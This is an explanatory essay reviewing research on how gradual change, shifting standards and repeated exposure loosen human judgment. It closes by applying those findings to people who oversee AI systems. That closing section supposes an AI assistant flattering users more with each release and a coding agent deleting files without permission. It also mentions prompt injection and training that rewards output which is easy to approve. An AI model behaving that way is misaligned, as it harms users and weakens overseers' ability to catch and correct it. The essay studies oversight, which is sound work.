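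These explanations lead to different advice for a supervisor. If people remember past conduct well but never compare it with the present, a reminder to think back to last January might be enough. If their memories are too coarse to show the change, the reminder will not help and they will need last January's records.

### Warming winters and frozen lakes

People can also underrate a gradual change even when they can see all the records. Liu, Snell and colleagues studied this in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, using graphs of a fictional town's winters from 1939 to 2019. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the research in 2025 as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. The figures below come from the manuscript.

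In the main experiment, 766 people each saw one graph, showing either a town's average winter temperature or whether its lake had frozen each year. The researchers paired the graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both kinds. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake records rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5, and those who saw temperatures rated it at 6.6. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen any temperatures. The gap was similar when the researchers used real records from five lakes, with ratings of 7.8 and 6.7.

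The yes-or-no records seem to have made a steady trend look sudden. In another experiment, 73 per cent of people who saw lake records thought the pattern clearly shifted at some point, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures, though neither series contained such a shift. If a lake freezes in nine winters out of ten at the start of the period and in one out of ten at the end, the graph will begin with a long run of "froze" and end with a long run of "did not freeze", and people can easily imagine a switch somewhere between them. Temperatures go up and down every year, so a slow rise is easier to dismiss as ordinary variation.

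Liu and colleagues also considered whether people simply found a lost skating season sadder than a warmer average. They replaced the lake labels with "above 29°F" and "below 29°F" and found that emotion explained part of the effect when the trend was unclear. When the trend was obvious, both sets of labels produced similar ratings.

Unlike participants in the visual experiments, these participants saw all 80 years at once, so they did not have to remember anything. The temperature group was less impressed by the change than the lake group, but its average rating of 6.6 suggests that participants did notice it. Liu and colleagues recognised that people who live through a changing climate see the evidence gradually and might respond differently.

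The finding suggests a practical use for fixed limits. If each estimate in the gradual condition of the penny-jar experiment were checked for whether it fell within 10 per cent of the true amount, the first three would pass and the remaining thirteen would fail. The first failure would come in Round 4, when the estimate rose by only 37 cents. However, whoever made this check would need to know the true amounts, and the approvers did not.

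### How much of this applies to approvers

In both conditions of the penny-jar experiment, the approver saw a new photograph and a new figure every round. Replacing $9.99 with $14.02 would have caused no more flicker on the screen than replacing $13.59 with $14.02. The flicker, or transient, that normally draws attention to a sudden change therefore cannot explain why the abrupt group was so much more likely to object. Its members had to read the new figure and compare it with the jar or with the figures they remembered.

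The approvers were very good at noticing the change, since all but one of the 38 refused to sign in Round 11. Viewers who saw one picture replaced by another after a blank screen missed roughly half of the changes. This difference is not surprising, because a photograph of a street contains dozens of things that might change, while an approver has a single number to watch. A number is also easier to remember than a shade of orange. Even someone who recalled only that the early estimates were "about ten dollars" would know that $14 was higher.

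Approvers also did not need to notice a change, because they had both the estimate and the jar in front of them. An approver who had forgotten every earlier round could still have seen that $13.59 was too high if she could judge the value of the pennies reasonably well.

In the visual experiments, viewers who missed a slow change in an actor's expression could still see the final expression, but did not realise that it had been different 12 seconds earlier. Similarly, an approver might not realise that the estimates had climbed from $10, but could still read an estimate of $13.59.

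She could accept that figure because her beliefs had shifted or her standard had loosened, even if she had noticed every increase. Change blindness could explain only a failure to notice how far the estimates had risen.

Failure to notice the gradual change could still have contributed to the approvals. The jars all held about $10, so the steady rise in the estimates was a clue that something was wrong. An approver who compared Round 10 with Round 1 would have found a difference of $3.58 between two very similar jars, but if she looked back only one round, the difference was about 40 cents, which she could easily have put down to a slightly fuller jar.

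The analogy works better where the change is the only evidence of wrongdoing. Suppose a salesman claims mileage for the same weekly trip, 40 miles in January and a mile more each month, reaching 51 miles in December. No single claim looks wrong to a manager who has never driven the route. She can catch him only by noticing that the claimed distance keeps rising. The audit example is different if the year-four accounts plainly break the law, because a careful auditor could reject them without looking at any other year.

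An experimenter could test whether approvers' beliefs had shifted with the estimates by using a sudden return to the starting point, as Hollingworth and Henderson did. After the last inflated figure, approvers would see an honest estimate of $10 and earn $1 for a correct verdict. Approvers who had only become tolerant of exaggeration would still know roughly what was in the jar and would accept the estimate, while those who had come to believe the inflated figures might reject it as too low.

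The published guesses from Study 2 suggest that roughly half of the gradual group would turn down the honest estimate of $10, if the figures are sound and the guesses were sincere. That estimate is within 10 per cent of the truth only if the jar holds no more than $11.11, and the group's guesses averaged $11.14.

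## Standards that move with recent experience

An approver who notices every increase can still accept the latest estimate if her standard has moved along with the figures. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that standards can move like this. In six of its seven experiments, people applied a label such as "blue" or "unethical" more readily as clear examples became rare. For ethics, this meant that people became stricter as bad cases became rarer, as they did in the auditing study by Richins and colleagues. An approver would overlook worsening misconduct if her standard shifted in the opposite direction. The researchers tested the effect of making examples more common only with coloured dots, and in that case people applied the label less readily.

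### Dots, faces and research proposals

In the first experiment, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, each for half a second, and decided whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. In the stable group, about half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. In the decreasing group, that share fell in steps from 50 per cent to 6 per cent between the 200th and the 350th dot. By the last 200 dots, the decreasing group often called colours in the middle of the range blue, though it had earlier called them not blue. The stable group's answers hardly changed.

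The shift appeared even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common. In an experiment with 91 students, they asked some to judge a given colour the same way throughout, and offered some of these students a $10 prize for consistency. The request alone did not reduce the shift. Among students also offered the prize, the shift was about 30 per cent smaller, by the researchers' statistical measure, than among those who received neither the request nor the offer. Only the five most consistent participants would win, so a larger or more certain reward might have reduced the shift further.

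Another 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rare, the students began to judge faces from the middle of the range as threatening.

The seventh experiment came closest to an approver's work. Eighty-four students acted as members of an institutional review board, which decides whether researchers may run a study on people. They read 240 short proposals, one at a time, and approved or rejected each.

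Levari and colleagues had written 381 proposals for experiments and asked 361 people online to rate a selection of them from 1 to 7 on whether the experiment should go ahead. They classed proposals with an average above 6 as ethical, those between 4 and 6 as ambiguous, and those at 4 or below as unethical. They then kept the 273 on which the raters agreed most closely. One ethical proposal was to ask volunteers to list the cities they would most like to visit. An ambiguous one was to give them a plant that was supposedly a natural remedy for itching but actually caused it. An unethical one was to ask them to lick a frozen piece of human faeces.

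The stable group saw the three kinds of proposal equally often. The decreasing group saw the same mix for the first 96 proposals, and then the share of unethical ones fell from a third to about 4 per cent. These students were more likely to reject ambiguous proposals during the last 48 proposals than during the first 48. The stable group showed no such change, and the difference between the groups was far too large to be explained by chance.

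This experiment is better evidence about tolerance than the penny-jar experiments because the students did not have to estimate a hidden quantity. Each proposal stated what the researchers would do. A student who rejected the itching-plant proposal late in the session knew the same facts as one who approved it early. The more natural explanation is therefore that the students changed what they were willing to allow, not what they believed, although some may have felt that a reviewer should reject something now and then.

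The result shows inconsistency rather than error, because there is no agreed answer to whether the plant study should go ahead. The penny-jar experiment could show error, because each estimate was either within 10 per cent of the true amount or not.

### When the cases became more common

Levari and colleagues reversed the procedure in an experiment with 22 students. One group saw the proportion of blue dots rise from 6 per cent in the first 200 dots to 50 per cent by the 351st. These students became less likely to identify a dot from the middle of the colour range as blue.

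If ethical judgments work the same way, a reviewer who sees more and more bad proposals will start to approve doubtful ones that she would once have rejected. The slippery-slope effect depends on this kind of drift in the judge's standard. But the researchers never made unethical proposals more common, so the evidence for drift in this direction is a small experiment on colour.

Even in that experiment, the shift was concentrated in the middle of the colour range, and students still recognised the bluest dots as blue. By analogy, frequent misconduct might make approvers lenient about borderline conduct but not about flagrant cases. An estimate 40 per cent above the true value would be flagrant to anyone who could judge the pennies well, though perhaps not to most of the participants.

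The researchers also varied how often clear cases appeared rather than how extreme they were. However, one of their experiments tested whether a gradual change has more effect than a sudden one. Among 37 students, some saw the share of blue dots fall in steps and others saw it drop from 50 to 6 per cent at once. Both groups' standards for blue shifted by about the same amount. The confidence interval allows for a difference of up to about a third of that shift, so gradualness could have had a modest effect but not a dominant one.

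This counts somewhat against the idea that a standard moves because the steps are small, since an abrupt change moved it about as far. However, both groups then judged at least 450 dots at the new level, and a difference that lasted only for the first few dozen dots could easily have disappeared in that time. The penny-jar approvers, by comparison, had only six rounds after the jump.

### Comparing a case with its predecessors

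One explanation for these shifts is that people judge a case by its place among the others they have seen. Under range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965, the judgment depends on both where the case lies between the lowest and highest values seen and the share of cases that fall below it.

Take a dot exactly halfway between the purplest and the bluest. When half the dots come from the blue half of the range, it is bluer than 50 per cent of them. When only 6 per cent do, it is bluer than 94 per cent. If range and rank count equally, its score for blueness rises although its colour has not changed:

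before: (0.50 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.50

after: (0.50 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.72

Levari tested this account in 2022. When he extended the range of the rarer category so that an ambiguous case kept its relative position, the shift shrank or disappeared, according to Albrecht and Spektor's summary in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025).

However, range-frequency theory gives little support to the slippery-slope effect. In a series that keeps getting worse, each new case is the worst so far, so it sits at the top of both the range and the ranking and should look extreme. The theory can explain why an approver who has seen $14 estimates would be relaxed about one of $11.20, but not why she would accept the $14 estimates.

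Robert Wilson, a psychologist at the University of Arizona, offered a different account in 2018, in which each judgment depends on recent cases and also on the person's own recent answers. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, set out his equation, which can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ + β_f·f + β_F·F + β_C·C

Here p is the probability that someone calls a case blue or unethical, and f is the strength of the current case. F and C are running totals of past cases and past answers, with recent ones counting most. The β values determine how much each influence matters, and β₀ is the person's general readiness to apply the label.

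Past cases and past answers influence judgment in opposite directions. After a run of harmless proposals, an ambiguous one looks worse by contrast, but a reviewer who has just approved several is also inclined to approve again. The shift that Levari and colleagues found appears when the contrast effect is stronger. Wilson argued that both influences operate even when the mix of cases stays constant, and that their strength then predicts how much people's judgments will shift once the mix changes.

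When conduct worsens, the two influences can work together. An approver who has signed for several slightly inflated estimates has seen high figures, so the next one looks ordinary, and is also in the habit of signing. The next estimate also looks ordinary to an approver who has been refusing, but that approver is in the habit of refusing. This could help explain why approvals varied so much from person to person in the penny-jar experiment.

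### Later tests

Devine and colleagues, who included Levari and Wilson, repeated the dots and ethics experiments with 60 younger and 60 older adults. Among participants who saw blue dots become rare, the share who identified a dot a third of the way towards blue as blue rose from 19 to 73 per cent for younger adults and from 30 to 58 per cent for older adults. In the ethics task, younger adults became stricter as unethical proposals grew rare, but older adults showed no significant shift.

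The researchers suspected that older people repeat their earlier answers more, which would steady their judgments. They found signs of this with the dots but not with the proposals. Timing may also explain the steadier judgments, because the older group took about 2.4 seconds longer over each proposal. Wilson had noticed that the original effect was smallest in the ethics experiment, where cases were about five seconds apart, compared with less than one second for the dots. If the influence of earlier cases fades within seconds, we can learn little from these experiments about an auditor who sees a client's accounts once a year. Devine and colleagues pointed out that judgments outside the laboratory are often hours, days or months apart.

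Feedback also affects which way people's standards move. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, analysed the answers of 51 people who judged dots online while the share of blue ones dropped from 50 to 10 per cent. Without feedback, they called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the original experiments. With feedback after every dot, they called fewer of them blue. They could tell the colours apart about equally well in both cases, and only where they drew the line between them changed.

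Lyu and colleagues proposed that people without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who had already done the task with feedback showed no shift when they later did it without feedback.

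The idea that people compensate suggests one way an approver could become lenient. A supervisor used to sending back one report in ten may keep sending back about one in ten as the reports get worse, because rejecting half would feel excessive. Lyu and colleagues did not test this, since the targets in their experiments only became rarer.

Feedback would not necessarily keep her standard in place either. In the experiments, it reversed the drift instead of stopping it. This fits older research in which people searching simulated airport X-rays missed more weapons when weapons were rare. Albrecht and Spektor found a similar bias in a small neural network they trained on correct answers. When one category was rare, the network missed 39 per cent of the cases in that category. They concluded that simple learning from a sequence may not be enough to produce the shift seen in people. But training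 on correct answers is much like giving a person feedback, so the network's bias is roughly what one would expect from the human results.

The colour result has held up fairly well in other researchers' experiments, though not always. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports two experiments that reproduced it. But in March 2026 Lukas Röseler reported that one of his students had failed to replicate the original paper's first experiment with online participants. He was commenting on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page that nominates the paper for replication. He had reproduced the published result from the original data himself, and was looking for partners for further tests. The student's failure is hard to interpret because Röseler's comment gives no sample size, and Lyu and colleagues did find the shift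 online.

The evidence is thinner for social and ethical judgments. Devine and colleagues repeated the ethics result only in younger adults, and their team included two people who already had a stake in the topic. Albrecht and Spektor cite research in which people's idea of an overweight body shifted for women's bodies but not for men's, which a general rule about frequency would not predict.

### A model of a moving reference point

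The simple model below illustrates how a standard that follows recent experience could let gradual inflation pass. It is not fitted to any data. *Sequence Effects in the Categorization of Tones Varying in Frequency* (Stewart and Brown, 2004) examines similar models, in which people classify a tone only by how it differs from a few recent ones.

Suppose an approver carries a reference point, r, and compares each new estimate, x, with it:

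gap = x − r

She objects if the gap is larger than her tolerance, τ. Whether or not she objects, her reference point then moves a fraction α of the way towards the new estimate:

new r = r + α × gap

If α is 0, the reference point never moves and she applies a fixed rule. If α is 1, she compares each case only with the one before. Between these extremes, her reference point is an average of everything she has seen, weighted towards recent cases much as the running total of past cases is in Wilson's equation. At α = 0.3, the last five cases carry 83 per cent of the weight.

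Now let the estimates rise by a constant step, s. After each round the reference point closes a fraction α of the gap, and the next estimate opens it again by s:

next gap = (1 − α) × gap + s

The gap grows toward s/α but never exceeds it, because at that size the amount closed (α × gap) equals the amount added (s). If s/α is below τ, the approver never objects, however high the estimates climb.

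In the penny-jar experiment, s was about $0.40. A tolerance of $1.00 corresponds to the 10 per cent limit on a $10 jar. With a reference point that starts at $10, the gaps are:

| Round | Estimate | Fixed $10 standard | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| 2 | $10.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| 3 | $10.80 | $0.80 | $0.68 | $0.60 |
| 4 | $11.20 | $1.20 | $0.88 | $0.70 |
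| 5 | $11.60 | $1.60 | $1.01 | $0.75 |
| 11 | $14.00 | $4.00 | $1.30 | just under $0.80 |
| 12 | $14.00 | $4.00 | $0.91 | $0.40 |

The approver with a fixed standard objects in Round 4. At α = 0.3, the gap grows toward $1.33, and the approver objects only one round later. At α = 0.5, the gap stays below $0.80 and she never objects, so a slightly faster reference point is enough to make her miss the inflation entirely.

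In the abrupt condition, the reference point is still $10 when the $14 estimate arrives in Round 11. The gap is therefore $4.00, and every approver objects.

But if the estimates stay at $14, a moving reference point approaches that figure. At α = 0.5, the gap halves each round, from $4.00 to $2.00 to $1.00, and the approver accepts the estimates from Round 13 onward. At α = 0.3, she accepts them from Round 15. The model predicts that people will come to accept a sudden change if it persists, as some of the abrupt group apparently did.

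This prediction holds only if the reference point moves towards estimates the approver has rejected. If it moved only after an approval, as Gino and Bazerman's account implies, she would keep rejecting $14 estimates indefinitely.

The model can also reproduce the puzzling rise in the gradual group's approvals between Rounds 11 and 12, when the estimates levelled off. At α = 0.3, the approver objects in every round from 5 to 11 and starts accepting in Round 12. Any α between about 0.28 and 0.39 produces the same switch in Round 12.

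Much of the gradual group's leniency in the model comes from exposure to high estimates, whatever their order. At α = 0.3, the reference point rises from $10 to $12.70 by the start of Round 11. If the approver had seen the same ten estimates in a random order, the reference point would have reached about $11.75 on average. Almost two-thirds of the rise would therefore have occurred without a steady increase in the estimates.

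Taken literally, the model makes the absurd prediction that an approver with α = 0.5 would still be signing after 50 steps of 40 cents, when the estimate for a $10 jar had reached $30. People presumably keep some memory of the original price, and a little is enough to change the outcome. If the approver's standard is 80 per cent moving reference point and 20 per cent the original $10, she objects in Round 6.

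The model also cannot separate a change in belief from a change in tolerance. If the reference point is $12.70, the approver might now think the jar holds that much, or she might still think it holds $10 but have come to regard $2.70 of padding as normal. The equations and her approvals are the same in both cases. At α = 0.3, the reference point would be $13.37 after Round 12, but the gradual group in Study 2 guessed an average of $11.38 at that stage, so a reference point that had moved that far could not have been only a belief about the pennies.

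## Wrongdoing that seems less wrong when met repeatedly

An approver's standard may loosen even if the conduct she judges is not getting worse. In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) reported seven experiments in which 3,301 participants rated misdeeds including everyday wrongs, business misconduct and the sharing of fake news. They judged misdeeds they had already read about as less unethical and less deserving of punishment than new ones.

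If approvers react in the same way, an auditor could gradually come to find a client who commits the same breach every year more acceptable, even if the breach never gets worse. Repetition might also partly explain why more of the abrupt group in the penny-jar experiment signed for $14 as the rounds went on. But the effect is only a few points on a 100-point scale, far too small to account for that rise on its own.

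### Two weeks of text messages

In Effron's experiments, only minutes passed between one reading and the next. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested whether the effect would hold in daily life. For 15 days they texted five news headlines a day to 607 adults in the United States. Participants earned 5 cents each time they texted back a rating of how interesting a headline was, which gave them a reason to read it.

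Many of the headlines were filler, but eight falsely reported wrongdoing by companies or their staff, for example that a flight attendant had slapped a seven-month-old baby for crying. On Day 16, participants rated these eight deeds and eight new ones from 0 (not at all unethical) to 100 (extremely unethical). Including that day's reading, they had seen two of the repeated headlines twice, two four times, two eight times and two 16 times. The researchers rotated the headlines across participants, so a deed that was new to some was familiar to others.

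The repeated deeds scored 79.40 on average and the new ones 80.85. After accounting for differences among people and headlines, Pillai and colleagues estimated the effect of repetition at 1.43 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.6.

Ratings fell further the more often people had seen a headline, but each extra viewing made less difference than the one before. The fitted curve was:

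fall in rating = 0.80 × ln(number of viewings)

By this estimate, ratings fall by 0.6 points after two viewings and 2.2 points after 16. If that pattern held, lowering a rating by 10 points would take about 270,000 viewings, so repetition alone will not persuade many people that slapping a baby is acceptable.

The effect is also small compared with the differences between people. Some participants were stricter overall than others, and their average ratings had a standard deviation of about 12.7 points, nine times the effect of repetition. The standardised effect size, dz, was 0.12. This is the average difference between ratings of repeated and new deeds, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across participants. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 55 per cent of people would rate the repeated deeds as less unethical than the new ones, and 45 per cent would rate them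 as more unethical.

The result is small but easier to trust than those of the 2009 paper. Pillai and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and published their data. Every participant rated both new and repeated deeds, so dropouts could not have made the ratings in one condition stricter than in the other. Only three participants guessed that the study was about a link between repetition and moral judgment.

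### Duller feelings, milder judgments

Effron's main explanation is that people judge a deed partly by their feelings. A description of it shocks them less the second time, and they take their weaker reaction as a sign that the deed is less serious.

The text-message study offers some support for this. Participants also rated how angry each deed made them, and they gave repeated deeds anger ratings about 2 points lower. Repetition softened their moral judgments by 1.43 points. In the researchers' statistical model, the drop in anger accounted for 0.97 of those points, and a sense that the deeds were less unusual accounted for another 0.25. Perhaps people mistake a familiar deed for a common one, and think common behaviour more acceptable.

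Because people rated their anger and the wrongness of the deed in the same survey, those figures cannot show which changed first. Someone who had already decided that a deed was less serious might have reported less anger to match.

Effron had earlier tested the explanation by telling participants to base their moral judgments on reason, not emotion, and the moral repetition effect disappeared. This is better evidence because he changed how people judged instead of only measuring what they felt. Some doubt remains, since the instruction may also have made them think harder or look for a rule to apply. Either way, the result suggests that the effect could be weaker in auditors, whose job is to apply written standards.

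Repetition can dull people's feelings about a deed without making them judge it more leniently. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, argued that repetition can also make a deed seem infamous, which leads people to judge it more harshly. In one experiment, they showed participants that each repeated deed had drawn over a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled participants' feelings but no longer made them more lenient. A supervisor who keeps hearing that others object to a practice might therefore go on condemning it after it has stopped upsetting her.

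### Repetition from different sources

The text messages repeated each headline word for word. Two experiments in the online supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* were a little closer to ordinary life. In the first, participants saw several headlines about the same deed, each from a different news outlet. In the second, the headline stayed the same, but a different social-media user appeared to share it each time. Participants saw each repeated deed three times, including when they rated it.

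Effron is an author of most of this research, so a test by another team is valuable. Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *True and Moral by Repetition*, tested positive stereotypes such as "Women are nurturing". After explaining how stereotypes cause harm, they asked 90 people in the United States how wrong it would be to apply each one to a new member of the stereotyped group. Participants had seen half of the stereotypes once before, for two seconds each, and judged these slightly less wrong to use.

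| Experiment | People | Fall in rating (0–100 scale) | dz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effron, two experiments with similar headlines | 1,261 | 3.1 | 0.25 |
| Pillai and colleagues, text messages | 607 | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| Brady and Effron, different news outlets | 1,003 | 1.9 | 0.11 |
| Brady and Effron, different social-media users | 807 | 3.1 | 0.15 |
| Mattavelli and colleagues, stereotypes | 90 | 2.1 | 0.27 |

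The results agree well on the effect's direction and rough size. The stereotype study adds the least evidence because it is small. In its own analysis, the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if repetition had an effect as if it had none.

Brady and Effron expected a smaller effect when the reports came from several sources, since wide coverage suggests that a deed is infamous. They compared their experiments with Effron's earlier ones and found a difference that only just reached significance (z = 1.964, against the usual cut-off of 1.96). When the reports came from different social-media users, though, the effect was as large as in the earlier work. Their experiment with a million negative reactions is stronger evidence for the role of infamy than this comparison.

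Accountability did not seem to protect people either. In the social-media experiment, some participants imagined that friends, co-workers and strangers would see their ratings, while others were told their answers would stay confidential. Brady and Effron had predicted a weaker effect in public. The effect was 3.9 points in public and 2.3 in private, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.051). Imagining an audience is a milder form of accountability than signing a set of accounts, so the result is weak evidence about auditors who could lose their licence.

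### How much repetition could explain

If the 2009 figures are sound, the timing of approvals in the penny-jar experiment looks much like a repetition effect. In both groups, approval rose sharply the second time people saw an estimate of about $14 and changed much less after that. Pillai and colleagues describe a similar pattern in one of Effron's experiments, where people became more lenient between their first and second encounters with a deed, but not between the second and the sixth.

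The sizes do not match at all. In the social-media experiment, different people's ratings of the same deed had a standard deviation of about 27 points. If such ratings follow a bell curve, and people approve a deed whenever they rate it below some fixed level of wrongness, a 3-point fall in ratings would raise approval from 50 per cent to about 55 per cent. For a deed that almost everyone rejects, approval would rise only from 3 per cent to just under 4.

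On the same assumptions, ratings would have had to fall by more than 40 points to produce the abrupt group's rise from 3 to 37 per cent. Repetition probably could not have dulled observers' feelings much, since an inflated guess about a jar of pennies is unlikely to make anyone very angry to begin with.

Repetition can also make people more likely to believe a claim, which psychologists call the illusory-truth effect. In the text-message study, participants rated repeated headlines as more likely to be true than new ones (51.1 versus 47.3 on a scale from 0 to 100). Someone who believes a headline about corporate misconduct thinks the misconduct happened, but an approver who believes an inflated estimate sees no misconduct. Approvers could therefore accept repeated estimates because they have come to believe them. But a difference of about 4 points in 100 is again much too small to explain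 the abrupt group's behaviour, unless people are far easier to sway about pennies than about news.

These experiments may understate how much exposure affects someone like an auditor. Participants read about the same deed again, whereas an auditor sees a new misstatement each year. The researchers also measured the effect by comparing ratings of familiar deeds with ratings of new ones. If two weeks of bad news had numbed participants to corporate wrongdoing in general, they would have rated both kinds of deed more leniently, and the comparison would not have shown this. To measure general numbness, the researchers would have needed another group that spent the two weeks reading about something harmless.

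However, the delay between readings makes this evidence more relevant to auditors than the experiments with coloured dots, in which the influence of earlier cases might have faded within seconds. Pillai and colleagues still found an effect a day or more after people had last read a headline, though none of these studies tested a delay as long as a year.

### Separating repetition from small steps

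To test whether gradual worsening has an effect beyond that of repetition, an experimenter would show two groups the same number of bad cases, with severity rising for one group and staying constant for the other. The constant level is hard to choose, and the best solution is probably to use two different levels.

Imagine approvers who review an employee's travel claims. Every claim comes with a receipt for $50, so nobody has to guess the true cost, and a change in belief about it is unlikely. The employee claims the following amounts:

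| Group | First ten claims | Claim 11 | Total padding before Claim 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | $52, $54 and so on up to $70 | $72 | $110 |
| Constant at the average | $61 each time | $72 | $110 |
| Constant at the final level | $72 each time | $72 | $220 |
| Honest until the last claim | $50 each time | $72 | $0 |

The experimenter would compare how many people in each group approve Claim 11. Later claims for $72 would be less useful because they would be repetitions.

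If only the number of bad cases matters, the first three groups should approve Claim 11 about equally often, and more often than the group that saw honest claims. If worsening in small steps also matters, the rising group should approve it more often than either constant group.

Neither constant group would be a sufficient comparison on its own. People who have seen ten claims for $61 face a sudden increase of $11, which may alarm them, so they could be stricter than the rising group even if small steps don't loosen standards. People who have seen $72 from the start face no increase, but they have seen twice as much padding in total as the rising group. They may also have rejected the first claim and stuck to that decision. If the rising group were more lenient than both, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the sudden increase or the amount of padding.

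Such an experiment would need to be large. If about half of the approvers would sign anyway, it would take roughly 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points. About 50 in each would be enough to detect a gap of 28 points, like the one in the first penny-jar experiment. The researchers who studied headlines could detect small effects with fewer people because each participant rated both new and repeated deeds. An experimenter could do the same by giving every approver claims from four employees, one for each row of the table, but the honest employee might make the others look worse.

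The same experiment could test whether duller feelings make people lenient. The experimenter would tell half of the approvers to judge by reason alone, as Effron did. If duller feelings are a cause, the instruction should make the two constant groups stricter. Approvers in the rising group might still be lenient if they were comparing each claim with the last, because even careful reasoning could lead them to conclude that a $2 difference is too small to bother with.

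## People who rate AI output or approve AI actions

Many people now rate chatbots' answers, review code that an AI wrote, or approve the commands that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks using software tools) proposes to run. They usually judge one answer, one command or one release at a time. If the slippery-slope effect were real, they could overlook bad behaviour that developed slowly in an AI system, even though they would catch the same behaviour if it appeared overnight.

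Nobody appears to have directly tested whether people overlook AI misconduct that worsens gradually, by having one group judge behaviour that worsens in small steps and another judge behaviour that jumps to the same level. The closest studies were designed for other purposes. They show that people approve more as they gain experience with an AI system, but usually don't show why. They also show that people miss many sudden changes.

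### Whose drift the warnings are about

An AI's behaviour can drift, for example if an assistant flatters its users slightly more with each release. Users can also drift by gradually ceasing to read what they approve, even if the assistant stays the same. Most published warnings are about drift in people.

In a 2025 essay, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the sociologist Diane Vaughan's concept of the "normalization of deviance" to AI. It describes how organisations relax a safety rule, suffer no consequences, and come to treat the relaxed version as normal. Some accounts partly blame it for the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, endorsed the essay and connected it with his worry about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. He wondered whether anyone would care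 about the danger before such an attack caused headline-grabbing damage.

People relax their precautions because nothing has gone wrong yet, and this can happen even if the AI does not get worse. It has more to do with repeated exposure than with gradual changes in what they are judging.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly argues that individuals who oversee a system that is usually right stop checking it properly. It cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey that found this in experts as well as novices and found that training did little to prevent it. The paper concludes that asking people to approve more things would make them more complacent, so organisations should involve people only where they can judge competently.

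*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how human drift and AI drift could reinforce each other. Developers often train their systems on signs of user approval. If users approve carelessly and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour whatever is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are quick to skim. Such output then makes careful checking less likely. The paper presents this loop as possible but unmeasured.

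*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* discusses a version of the argument that applies to society as a whole. Jan Kulveit and colleagues claim that human influence could erode as people come to depend on AI. Their claim is more about institutions and incentives than about whether an individual notices a particular change.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is more relaxed about people approving AI actions with less scrutiny. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it also published data that others can interpret differently.

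### A sudden fall in the quality of advice

A chess experiment covers the abrupt side of the missing comparison between gradual and abrupt worsening. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed data from 100 people who each made 30 chess decisions. For each decision, they chose a move, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final choice. In one group, the AI was right 80 per cent of the time for the first 20 decisions and 20 per cent of the time for the last 10.

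| Decisions | AI's recommendations | Good final moves |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 20 | 80% right | 70% |
| 21 to 25 | 20% right | 21% |
| 26 to 30 | 20% right | 33% |

In the five decisions after the drop, participants did about as well as if they had followed every recommendation. Their first choices, made before they saw the advice, did not decline comparably, so they had not become worse at chess. They recovered a little over the last five decisions, but only four of the 48 people who had earlier done well enough for a fair comparison regained at least 90 per cent of their earlier performance.

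Here the AI's behaviour changed abruptly and by design, and nobody measured the players' standard. The result shows that a large, sudden change does not protect people straight away. It cannot show whether a slow decline would have been worse, because no group experienced one.

A slow decline probably would be harder to catch, but for a reason that has nothing to do with psychology. When advice is simply right or wrong, a change in its reliability is a change in how often errors occur, and nobody can see a frequency in a single case. Suppose a careful user records whether each recommendation was right, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The number of recommendations she needs at each level of reliability is roughly:

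| Reliability falls from | Recommendations needed at each level |
|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 300 |
| 80% to 50% | 40 |
| 80% to 20% | 10 |

A user who only compares this month with last month could miss a decline of 10 points a month, however strict she is, because she has too little data to detect it. The gap soon becomes large enough to see if she compares this month with the first month instead. Her standard has not changed, unlike that of an approver whose reference point moves.

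That kind of drift differs from the penny-jar experiment, where every case was a little worse than the one before. An AI system could drift either way. A coding agent might delete files without permission more and more often, or it might delete steadily more important files at a constant rate. A user could recognise the second kind from a single bad enough case.

People do react to a run of bad answers, sometimes too strongly. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants bet on whether an AI's answers were right, and the researchers inserted a run of one to nine confident but wrong answers. Participants bet less afterwards, and longer runs lowered their bets further, up to a point. They adjusted again as they saw more answers with accurate confidence levels, but still bet too little to benefit fully from the system.

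### Scoring an unchanged idea twice

Changes in raters' standards matter especially to companies that train AI systems on human ratings. If raters become more generous, a new version can score higher than the last without being better.

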